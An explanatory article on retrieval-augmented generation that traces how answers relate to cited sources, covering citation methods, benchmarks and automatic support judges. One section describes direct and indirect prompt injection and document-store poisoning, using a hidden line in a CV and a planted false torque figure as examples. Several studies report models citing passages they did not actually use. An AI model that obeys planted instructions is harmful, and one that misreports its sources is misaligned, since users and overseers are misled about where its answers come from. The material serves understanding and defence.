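# Tracing language model answers to source documents, and prompt injection in retrieval-based systems

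## How a retrieval-based system answers a question

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software answers a question by fetching passages from a document store and giving them to a language model along with the question. A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned in training from a very large body of writing. Training leaves many facts in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so its output can include those facts without any document. But knowledge in the weights goes out of date and rarely covers a firm's own manuals, and a reader cannot easily find where a statement came from. With a document store, an editor can replace an outdated page without retraining the model, and a reader can check a statement against the page.

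Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They connected a text generator to a search index of Wikipedia and trained the generator jointly with the component that encodes questions. Many later systems skip that training. Developers take a model that is already trained and add the retrieved text to its input, as Asai, Zhong and colleagues explain in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024). The answer then depends on text that somebody else wrote. Readers want to know which part of that text an answer rests on, and people with something to gain may try to plant their own text.

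### From the manual to the context

Suppose a technician asks a maintenance assistant how much torque the casing bolts on a P-40 pump need. The pump's manual lists 45 newton metres in a table near the back. The pump and manual are fictitious, but the steps below are those of published systems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists seven steps in a practical pipeline, from cleaning up the source files to writing an answer with citations.

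Most of the preparation happens before anyone asks a question. Software converts the manual into plain text, keeps its headings as metadata, and cuts it into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million blocks of 100 words. Commercial defaults are larger. OpenAI's *Vector Stores* reference page gives a default maximum of 800 tokens (words or fragments of words) per passage, with an overlap of 400 between neighbours. With this overlap, most sentences of the pump manual appear in two passages.

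Cutting a document into passages can separate facts from their context. If a cut falls between the torque table and the heading above it, the passage with the figure 45 no longer contains the name of the pump. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, put the page title in front of every 100-token passage, which reduces this problem. An answer can also be lost entirely if the software discards the text that contains it. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes tests with passages of 80 to 140 tokens, without overlap, in which the software discarded leftovers of about 20 tokens or fewer. The researchers therefore recorded, for each passage size, whether the correct answer was still in the passages.

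An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meaning get similar vectors. The same happens to the technician's question. The usual measure of closeness, which *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (2026) sets out for a technical setting, is the cosine similarity of the question vector q and the passage vector p:

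sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the question's vector is (3, 4) and the torque passage's is (4, 3), their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. A passage on paint colours at (4, −3) scores 0. The system ranks all passages by this score and keeps the best k, a number the developer picks.

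Searching by meaning works poorly for part numbers, where an exact match matters more, so many systems add a keyword search. According to OpenAI's documentation, its file search tool rewrites the question, splits a complicated one into several searches, and then runs both kinds of search. The next step is reranking, a slower and more careful second sort of the candidates. Wallat and colleagues fetched 30 passages by keyword, reranked them with a neural model, and passed on the top five. How much reranking helps depends on what information it adds to the original search. In *A Systems-Level Analysis*, reranking had little measurable effect, probably because it relied on nearly the same similarity signal as the original search.

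Finally, the software assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it writes the answer. In the experiments of *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the context was a single prompt to GPT-5 containing one sentence of instruction, then the five best passages in document order, then the question. OpenAI's tool allows up to 20 passages. At 800 tokens each, these total 16,000 tokens, of which the torque table may be only a few lines.

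### The probability of an answer

The model writes its reply token by token. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it, and repeats. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, write the probability of a whole response R, given a context C and a question Q, as the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | C, Q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

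If the assistant answers "45 newton metres" in three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the probability of the whole answer is their product, about 0.85. Without the torque table in the context, the probability of "45" might drop to 0.05 while the units stay as likely as before, and the product would fall to about 0.05. Ablation uses this comparison by removing parts of the context and measuring how the answer's probability changes. Long answers have tiny probabilities even when each token is likely (a hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003), so researchers usually work with logarithms.

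The probability the model assigns to an answer applies only to that exact wording, so "45 Nm" and "45 newton metres" have different probabilities even though a technician would treat them as the same answer. The probability also does not directly measure whether the answer is true. If the manual contains a misprint, the model may well assign the misprinted figure a probability near 1.

In the 2020 design there was a fairly direct way to see which passage lay behind a word. The generator processed each retrieved passage separately, and the system averaged the resulting probabilities, weighting each passage z by its retrieval score for the question x:

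p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Lewis and colleagues also tested a variant that recalculated the weight of each retrieved passage for every token. When it wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, a passage mentioning the novel received most of the weight at the word "Sun", and the weights then evened out. Without retrieval, the generator could complete the title correctly from "The Sun", so retrieval had apparently selected the book, and knowledge stored in the generator's parameters had supplied the rest of its name.

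*Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, a survey by Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), still gives the averaging formula, but its step-by-step procedure joins all the passages to the question before the model writes anything. Once the passages are joined, the formula no longer yields a weight for each one, so finding out which passage mattered takes a separate measurement.

### Truth, support and influence

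When the assistant answers "45 newton metres" and cites page 62, a technician could ask whether the figure is true, whether page 62 supports it, and whether page 62 influenced the answer. The page supports the figure if a reader could conclude it from that page. The page influenced the answer if the model would have answered differently without it.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguished support from influence in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. They noticed that two research communities used the word "attribution" for different things. One looked for sources that back up a statement (corroborative attribution, here called support), and the other for training documents that caused the model to produce it (contributive attribution, here called influence). They argue that many uses need both. A lawyer, for example, has to know that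 a generated document complies with local law and which earlier documents its wording borrows from. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later applied the idea of influence to the model's context.

In an example from *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), a model gives a correct answer but cites a passage that does not support it. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then copied four words of that reply into another retrieved passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. The added words did not influence the answer, because the model had already given it without them. The experiment cannot show whether the model relied on the Ledger passage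 or on its own weights.

On Natural Questions, a set of real user questions answered from Wikipedia, the citation followed the copied words for 52 of 371 claims (14%). On a set built from web pages, it did so for 3% of claims.

A passage can also influence an answer without supporting it. Suppose the torque table has another row for a larger pump, and the assistant gives that pump's 60 newton metres as the figure for the P-40. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that in such a case a search for supporting text may find nothing, whereas a search for influential text would find the misread row. An answer can also be right when no retrieved passage supports it. The 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, using knowledge in its weights or clues that fell short of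 stating the answer.

Wallat and colleagues combine these ideas in a definition of a faithful citation. A citation that links a statement s to a document a is faithful if

- a is among the documents retrieved for the context,
- a supports s, and
- a had a causal effect on s.

Support is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The causal condition is harder to test, and Wallat and colleagues admit that their definition is somewhat abstract. They derive two checks from it. First, if someone alters the relevant information in a faithfully cited document, the statement should change, or the model should reach it another way. Second, adding irrelevant documents should not move the citation if the answer stays the same. Khan and Bhuyan's cartoon passage fails the second check.

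The influence test can miss a passage the model used if the same information is available by another route. When two overlapping passages both contain the torque table, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, so by the test's strict wording neither made a difference, even though the model may have used both. This would happen routinely with OpenAI's default overlap.

### Why instructions and data share one stream

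The context for the pump question combines text from sources with quite different authority. The developer wrote the instruction, the technician typed the question, and the passages may come from the manufacturer, a supplier or an unknown website. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens, including labels such as "Context:" and the special markers around a user's message.

*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes the security problem with this arrangement. Developers were building services on OpenAI's GPT-3 by adding user input to the end of a prewritten prompt, and the programmer Riley Goodside had just shown that input phrased as an instruction could override the prompt. Willison named the attack prompt injection, after SQL injection, in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Willison (2025) has since credited the term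 to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who used it four months before he did.

Databases can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but one OpenAI model that already took instruction and input as separate fields was also vulnerable. By April 2023 he considered the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on current architectures. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, took up the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He explains that inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'", with no inherent distinction between data and instruction. Developers can train a model to prioritise certain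 instructions, or mark which text is data, but he thinks these measures try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and they may never stop prompt injection completely.

In direct prompt injection, the person using the system types the hostile instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that a model will later read as data, and so needs no access to the system. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it on systems including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV, addressed to the model that screens applications. For the pump assistant, the instructions could arrive in a supplier's service bulletin that somebody uploads to the document store. Later incidents, described below, followed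 the same pattern.

Knowledge corruption doesn't require giving the model any instructions. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an attack in which someone adds texts to the document store so that the model gives an answer chosen by the attacker to a question the attacker has also chosen. For the P-40, the planted text might list a false torque. The attack works only if the search retrieves the planted text for that question and the model uses it over the content of the genuine manual.

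The two attacks leave different evidence for anyone tracing an answer. An injected instruction can influence an answer without supporting any of its claims, so checking citations for support has some chance of exposing it. The same check would not expose a false torque table, because the table does support the false figure. Wallat and colleagues note that a wrong answer may carry a correct citation. If the model took the figure from the table and cited it, the citation meets every condition for faithfulness, even though a bolt tightened to that figure would be too tight.

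### Precision, recall and attack success rate

Papers on tracing report most results as precision and recall. Suppose the context holds 20 passages, 4 of which influenced the answer, and a tracing tool flags 5 passages, including 3 of those 4. Its precision, the share of flagged passages that influenced the answer, is 3/5 or 60%. Its recall, the share of influential passages that it flagged, is 3/4 or 75%. Either figure alone can make a tool look better than it is. For example, a tool that flags all 20 passages has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 20%.

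Citation precision is the share of citations whose passage supports the claim, and citation recall is the share of statements that have a correct citation. If the assistant writes five statements with six citations, and four of the citations support their claims but cover only three of the statements, precision is 67% and recall is 60%. Wallat and colleagues warn that trivial citations can skew average scores. In one of their examples, the model cited three documents for a book title that the question had supplied and none for the fact the user wanted.

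Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system produces what the attacker wanted. Zou and colleagues calculate it over target questions, so if an attacker picks ten questions about the pump and the assistant gives the attacker's answer to seven, the rate is 70%. The rate depends on which questions a study counts, so the denominator is worth checking in every study. If the search retrieved the planted passages for only eight of the ten questions, a study that counted only those eight would report 88% for the same attack.

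How often the unwanted answer would have appeared without the attack also matters. If the assistant gives the attacker's figure for one of the ten questions before anyone plants anything, the attack has added 60 percentage points. Khan and Bhuyan subtract the results of a control run like this in their citation tests, and in one version of the test the correction turned an apparent effect of 79 to 90% into a negative one.

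## Citations that the model writes itself

When the pump assistant puts "page 62" after its torque figure, the reference is often a self-citation, meaning the model wrote it token by token, like the rest of the answer. Developers can ask for such references in the prompt, train a model to produce them, have a model add them to a finished answer, or turn on a citation feature from the model's vendor. None of these methods guarantees that the model used the cited text, though some guarantee that the text exists.

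### Asking for citations in the prompt

The cheapest method is to number the passages and tell the model to put the right number after each statement. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, tested seven models this way on long documents. They numbered every sentence of the document, gave the model one worked example, and had GPT-4o judge whether the cited sentences supported each statement. Their benchmark, LongBench-Cite, combines citation precision P and citation recall R into a single score, citation F1:

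F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The earlier pump example, with a precision of 67% and a recall of 60%, would score 63%. GPT-4o scored 65.6 and Claude 3 Sonnet 67.2, while the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 19.7. Open models often got the format wrong or found no evidence for a statement. GPT-4o's citations were also long, averaging 220 tokens, or about six sentences for a reader to search.

Citing while answering can make the answer worse. When GPT-4o had to cite, its correctness score fell from 78.2 to 69.4, while Claude 3 Sonnet's fell only from 78.3 to 77.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the format, which differs from what the models saw in training.

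Prompting a model to cite passages by number doesn't guarantee that its citations will be correct. The model may write a number that belongs to no passage, such as [9] when there are only five, or cite the wrong passage, such as [3] instead of [2]. A program can easily catch the first error, but it can't detect the second from the number alone.

### Training a model to cite

Zhang and colleagues used a larger model, GLM-4, to generate well-cited answers for training models on this task. GLM-4 first wrote a question and an answer about a long document. Software then used the answer's sentences to search the document for matching 128-token blocks, and GLM-4 added citations to those blocks. In a further pass, GLM-4 narrowed each citation to particular sentences. The researchers discarded any answer in which fewer than 20% of the statements had a citation, which left 44,600 examples.

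LongCite-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on this set, reached a citation F1 of 72.0, higher than GPT-4o's score and the 65.8 of the procedure that produced its training data. Its citations averaged 85 tokens. But GLM-4 had written the answers in those training examples before looking for evidence, so the model learned to cite passages that match a statement. The examples contain no information about which passages influenced the statement.

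Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, brought influence into the training. They score a citation by ablation, using the model's own probabilities. For a statement r, a context C and a set of cited sentences E, the reward is

log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The first term is high if the model can produce the statement from the cited sentences alone, and the second is low if it cannot produce the statement without them. Suppose the assistant assigns "45 newton metres" a probability of 0.80 given only the torque table and 0.05 given everything else. Citing the table then gives a reward of ln(0.80/0.05), or about 2.8. Citing the paint passage would give about −2.8 if the answer had a probability of 0.05 given only that passage and 0.85 given everything else. However, if the model could produce the torque from its weights alone, both probabilities would be high whatever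 it cited, and good and bad citations would receive nearly the same reward.

Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, which had a citation F1 of 73.8 in their own run. For each statement, they sampled ten candidate citations and kept the one with the highest reward, which raised F1 to 77.5 without changing the answers. They then trained the model to prefer the better citations over its original ones. The trained model scored 77.9 without sampling and 79.1 with it. The training had to correct for length, because the better citations tended to be slightly longer and the model could learn simply to cite more. Without that correction, F1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, fell from 64.1 to 60.5.

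The benchmark measures support, not the influence that the reward measures. The gain from 73.8 to 79.1 therefore shows that more citations back up their statements, but it doesn't show how many more are faithful.

*C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model represents a citation marker. In an ordinary language model, "[2]" is a generic symbol only weakly linked to the second document. In C2-Cite, each marker is a single token whose vector is the average of the vectors of all the tokens in the document it stands for. As the model writes, a small classifier predicts whether the next token should be a word or a citation. For a citation, the system compares the model's current internal state with the vectors of all the markers and picks the closest.

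With Llama-3-8B on ALCE, a benchmark of three question sets, this design reached an average citation F1 of 53.2. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 50.3. A model trained on the same data with ordinary markers scored 32.8, and this comparison is more informative because the training data is the same. However, the design chooses the document whose content is most similar to the current state, and a document can match a statement that the model could have produced without it.

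The two studies differ on whether citation training harms the answers. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary training on cited text lowered correctness compared with training on the same text without citations, and they suspect that the citation markers interrupt patterns the model learned earlier. LongCite-8B scored 71.7 for correctness, against 67.6 for a comparable model trained without citations. Zhang and colleagues compared some answers by hand and thought that the citation numbers helped the model keep track of which parts of a long document it had already covered.

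### Citing afterwards, and built-in citation features

A developer who doesn't want citations to interfere with the answer can add them after the answer is written. Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with citing while answering, using GLM-4. When the model saw the whole document and cited as it answered, its citation F1 was 65.4 and it kept 95% of its normal correctness. Methods that added citations afterwards left the answer unchanged, so they kept 100% of normal correctness, and their F1 ranged from 47.3 to 65.8. The highest F1, 79.1, came when the model saw only retrieved sentences and cited as it answered, but correctness fell to 79% of normal.

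Adding citations later guarantees that the answer doesn't change. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, because a search that runs after the answer is complete cannot show how the model arrived at it. The citations may still be useful to a technician who only wants to check the figure.

Vendors can offer a firmer guarantee about the quotation itself. Willison describes a pattern that the developer Matt Yeung named Deterministic Quoting, in which software copies each quotation directly from the source so that the model cannot alter it. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a similar method. The software splits each document into sentences, the model outputs references to them in a fixed format, and the software turns these into quoted text with a page number or character position. In May 2026 Anthropic described the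 results as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents".

That guarantee covers the existence and location of the quoted string. The model can still quote a real sentence from the pump manual that doesn't support the claim. The feature also doesn't guarantee that a citation will appear. Anthropic tells developers who extract values from documents to check that each value has at least one citation, and warns that a prompt asking only for structured data may produce few or no citations. The feature cannot cite images or scanned PDFs without extractable text.

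Chuang and colleagues ran the feature on LongBench-Cite with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured a citation F1 of 81.3, the highest in their comparison. They had to split the Chinese documents into sentences themselves because the feature had been citing blocks of about 800 tokens. All the scores below come from models released in 2024 or models built on those.

| Model | How it cites | Citation F1 on LongBench-Cite | Reported by |
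|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Prompt | 19.7 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Prompt | 65.6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Prompt | 67.2 | Zhang and colleagues |
| LongCite-8B | Training on cited answers | 72.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| LongCite-8B with SelfCite | Further training and sampling with the ablation reward | 79.1 | Chuang and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic's citation feature | 81.3 | Chuang and colleagues |

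### Post-rationalization

A model can score well on all of these measures and still cite sources it never used. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, where the model answers from memory and then attaches a source that matches. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" from memory and cite a page that says so. The output would be the same if the model had relied on the page.

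To expose the behaviour, they devised a test. They appended a short cited statement from the model's answer, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", to a different document and checked whether the citation moved to that document. Khan and Bhuyan later used this test in the Joker example.

The experiment used Natural Questions and a compressed 4-bit version of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically to answer with citations. The model cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it had previously judged that document relevant but not cited it, in 55% when it had already cited the document for something else, and in 12% (116 of 936) when the document was chosen at random.

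Wallat and colleagues summarise this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, which is broader than what they measured. The 57% comes from one of three kinds of altered document and counts only runs in which Command R+ repeated the original statement, which it did 63 to 70% of the time. The test also cannot establish that an answer came from memory. It does show that a few matching words are often enough for the model to cite a document, which is reason to doubt that the citation records where the answer came from.

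Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the control run described above. For relevant but uncited passages, they found rates of 14% on Natural Questions and 3% on web pages, as given earlier, and 9.1% and 14.8% on two other Wikipedia-based sets. The random-document result on Natural Questions, 10.8%, is close to the original 12%, but the main result is far below the original 57%.

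Several differences could explain the gap. Khan and Bhuyan used a different model and counted every statement, whether or not the model repeated it. They also allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to displace the original source to be cited. Command R+ could cite several documents and add the altered one to the list. Nobody has yet run both versions on the same model, so the size of each effect is unknown.

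Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to find correct answers makes its citations more honest. They used three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other groups had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None improved detectably, and R-Search was 3 percentage points worse on the web pages. However, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, and the researchers gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they had in training.

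Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable interpretation of the whole experiment. Once the researchers have appended the words to a passage, the passage does contain them, so a model told to answer only from the passages could legitimately cite it. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this interpretation fits. Readers still have a practical problem, because the cited passage contains the wording of the claim but no evidence for it, and an attacker can add such wording on purpose.

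### How Llama-3.1-8B decides to cite

Tests like these examine only the model's inputs and outputs. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied the computation in between, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model short factual questions from the PopQA dataset and ran each one twice, once with a relevant document in the context, such as the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form and length. They told the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

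After the answer word, the model has to choose between an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence. The researchers measured the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for these two tokens. They then used activation patching, which means copying the output of one internal component from one run into the other and seeing how far the choice shifts:

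score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the logit difference in the named run. Suppose the difference is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one. If copying a component from the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises the −4 to −2, its score is 2/8, or 0.25, so that component alone restores a quarter of the tendency to cite. Copying a component from the irrelevant run into the relevant run shows how much the model depends on it.

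Van Dort and Heuss found that no single component determines the citation. Many contribute, including both attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. The process begins with a match between names. An early layer adds information to the representation of "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries this information to "Uganda" in the question. Although the question is worded the same in both runs, swapping the internal representation at this second "Uganda" is enough to restore or break the citation. That representation apparently marks the name as one that also appears in the document.

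Layers 10 to 20 then seem to combine several checks. Corrupting one attention head there removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring any single head typically brought back only 10 to 30%. The researchers compare this to a logical AND, in which every condition must be true. Later layers combine the signals at the end of the answer and push the model towards writing either the bracket or the full stop.

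If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, one would expect its representation of the answer word to be central to the decision, but it was not among the most decisive components. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may cite using a heuristic that runs alongside the process that produces the answer. They did not trace the answering process, so we don't know how far the two overlap. The test could also usually be passed by matching names, because a randomly chosen sentence about another country's capital will rarely mention Uganda. A harder test would use a sentence about Uganda that doesn't answer the question, just as a passage about paint can name the P-40 without giving its torque.

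The researchers next tried to repair faulty citations by scaling the components' outputs. Multiplying the outputs of the citation-promoting components by 1.2 recovered more than 90% of missed citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying the outputs of the components that citing depends on by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 spurious citations. Across the whole dataset, the adjustment mainly changed how often the model cited. Increasing the outputs produced more correct citations with relevant documents and slightly more false ones with irrelevant documents. A multiplier of 1.1 worked best.

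They also applied the method, without retuning, to 6,808 HotpotQA questions. Here a citation counted as correct only if the model cited every required document and no others. The unmodified model did this for about 0.1% of questions, and amplification by 1.2 raised the rate to 2.4%. Amplification by 1.3 raised the number of questions with both a correct answer and fully correct citations from 4 to 124, which is still under 2% of the total.

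The figures are this low partly because the scoring is all-or-nothing. Zhang and colleagues, who gave partial credit, measured a citation F1 of 20.9 for the same model on HotpotQA questions. Some answers also named a source in words, such as "from Document 1", which the strict count probably missed. Still, even after the repair, more than 97% of the questions lacked a fully correct set of citations.

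The repairs were also judged by whether a citation appeared when the document was relevant, not by whether the model had used the document. Van Dort and Heuss studied one model with 8 billion parameters and mapped its components on short questions with a single document and a single sentence template. It is unknown whether larger models, or models trained to cite, rely on the same name matching, or what happens in longer answers that draw on several pages of a manual.

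## Checking whether a cited source supports the claim

A technician can check "45 newton metres, page 62" by opening page 62 and looking for that value. Researchers who check thousands of answers split each answer into claims, pair each claim with the text it cites, and have a person or a program judge whether the text supports the claim. Choices at each step can greatly change the final score, so two studies of the same product may report very different scores.

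### Claims, citations and judges

Much of this work follows a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement s is attributable to a set of source passages P if a typical reader would agree that "According to P, s", whether or not P is correct. The reader may have to reason a little. In one of the paper's examples, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968), so a reader can agree that he was 25 when it came out.

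This check works only on statements that are clear without their surrounding context. "He was 25 years old" has to become "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". For the pump assistant, "It is 45 newton metres" has to become a sentence about the casing bolts on the P-40. Otherwise, a page that gives 45 newton metres for a different pump would seem to support the answer. Rashkin and colleagues therefore had annotators decide whether they could understand a statement before judging whether the source supported it.

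A sentence can contain several facts, so some researchers split it into single facts. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, audited the AI-written summaries that appear above Google's search results. They had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, break each summary into single facts, replace pronouns with names, and drop headings and repetitions. Annotators then checked the 1,379 claims it had extracted from 100 summaries. Only 24 were faulty, but the model had left out 273 facts, and facts left out at this step are never checked against a source. The score also depends on whether whole sentences or single facts are scored. If a sentence states three facts and its source supports two, scoring the whole sentence gives a failure, while scoring each fact gives two successes out of three.

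Pairing claims with citations is hard because models often put one citation at the end of several sentences. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) used a program that applies such a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to decide which citations belong to a sentence. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page the summary cited, so a claim could pass even if the link beside it led to the wrong page.

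*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 estimate that human judgments cost roughly a dollar each. One cheaper option is an entailment model, a fairly small model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Another is to ask a general language model whether the source supports the claim.

### The ALCE measures

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE, the first reproducible benchmark for scoring citations automatically. By August 2025, nine other studies had reused it, according to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025). ALCE treats each sentence as one statement and uses an entailment model called TRUE as the judge. Write φ(text, s) = 1 if the judge finds that the text implies statement s, and 0 if not. Then:

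- The citation recall of s is 1 if s has at least one citation and φ(all its cited passages joined together, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other cited passages, s) = 1.
- The citation precision of c is 1 if s has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

The answer's recall is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations. Suppose the pump assistant writes three statements with four citations:

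| Statement | Cited passage | Content of the passage | Recall of the statement | Precision of the citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The casing bolts need 45 newton metres. | A | Torque table with this figure | 1 | 1 |
| The pump tolerates liquids up to 80 °C. | B | Temperature limit of 80 °C | 1 | 1 |
| (same statement) | C | Paint colours | | 0 |
| Replace the seal every year. | D | Advice to inspect the seal every year | 0 | 0 |

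Citation recall is 2/3 because two of the three statements are supported by the passages they cite. Citation precision is 2/4 because the citations to passages C and D don't count. Passage C is irrelevant because it does not imply the temperature limit on its own, and passage B implies the limit without it. Passage D scores 0 because the statement that cites it is unsupported.

Gao and colleagues did not want to penalize redundancy, since careful writers often cite more than one source. If B and C both gave the temperature limit, both would count. Both would also count if each supplied half of the evidence, because removing either would leave the statement unsupported. But if B were sufficient and C confirmed only part of the statement, ALCE would count C as irrelevant, while a human annotator could accept partial support. That is one reason the judge agreed with human verdicts less often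 on precision (77.6%) than on recall (85.1%). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.525 for precision and 0.698 for recall.

A citation score is also easy to inflate. A system that copies the top search result and cites it gets an almost perfect score, so ALCE measures fluency and correctness as well. Selecting answers by their automatic score can also inflate it. Gao and colleagues sampled four ChatGPT answers per question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. ALCE's automatic recall for the selected answers was 83.9%, compared with 79.3% from human annotators. Without that selection, the figures were 75.3% and 74.7%. Selection therefore improved recall as judged by humans, but by less than the automatic score suggested.

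### How far to trust an automatic judge

In early tests, language models were fairly good at judging whether a source supports a claim. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate when checking answers from Microsoft's New Bing. But New Bing ran on GPT-4, and the researchers warned that this might have inflated the result.

Li and colleagues then combined seven datasets of human judgments into AttributionBench, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. After training on the task, GPT-3.5 reached an F1 of about 80% averaged over the two classes. The researchers also examined more than 300 errors that GPT-3.5 had made without this training. In about 66% of them, the model had missed a detail or failed to draw an inference that a human would make. In another 26.8%, the annotators had seen the whole web page, but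 the model had been given only an excerpt.

Averages like these do little to predict how a judge will perform on a new kind of text. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested eight automatic scorers, ranging from simple word overlap to trained entailment models, on 1,610 human-labelled items from four of the AttributionBench datasets. It measured AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported claim above a randomly chosen unsupported one. Random scoring gives 0.50. The table shows three of the eight scorers, plus Claude Opus 4.8 prompted as a judge on a smaller sample.

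| Dataset | Average evidence length (words) | Entailment model | BERTScore (word similarity) | MiniCheck (trained claim checker) | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 103 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (AI search answers) | 82 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA (experts' questions) | 174 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 321 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

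The entailment model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA but close to chance on LFQA, where BERTScore was best. Long evidence may partly explain the poor result, since support may be spread over many sentences. It cannot fully explain it, because with evidence of matched length the model still scored 0.93 on AttributedQA and 0.60 on ExpertQA. Long answers alone do not explain it either, because the same model was again the best, at 0.80, on HAGRID, a separate set of long answers with short cited quotations.

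This makes it risky to choose a scorer by its results on other datasets. Ding and colleagues simulated a developer who picks the scorer with the best average on three datasets and uses it on the fourth. On average, the developer's choice fell 0.172 AUROC short of the best scorer for the fourth dataset. Always using MiniCheck would have reduced that gap to 0.044, but the developer would have needed results from all four datasets to know that.

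Claude Opus 4.8 always scored well above chance, and on ExpertQA it did clearly better than any of the cheap scorers. But it cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 72 of 480 items. Counting those as undecided lowers its range from 0.73–0.92 to 0.71–0.89. In a separate test on 160 items, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47), so agreement between two language models may just reflect a shared bias.

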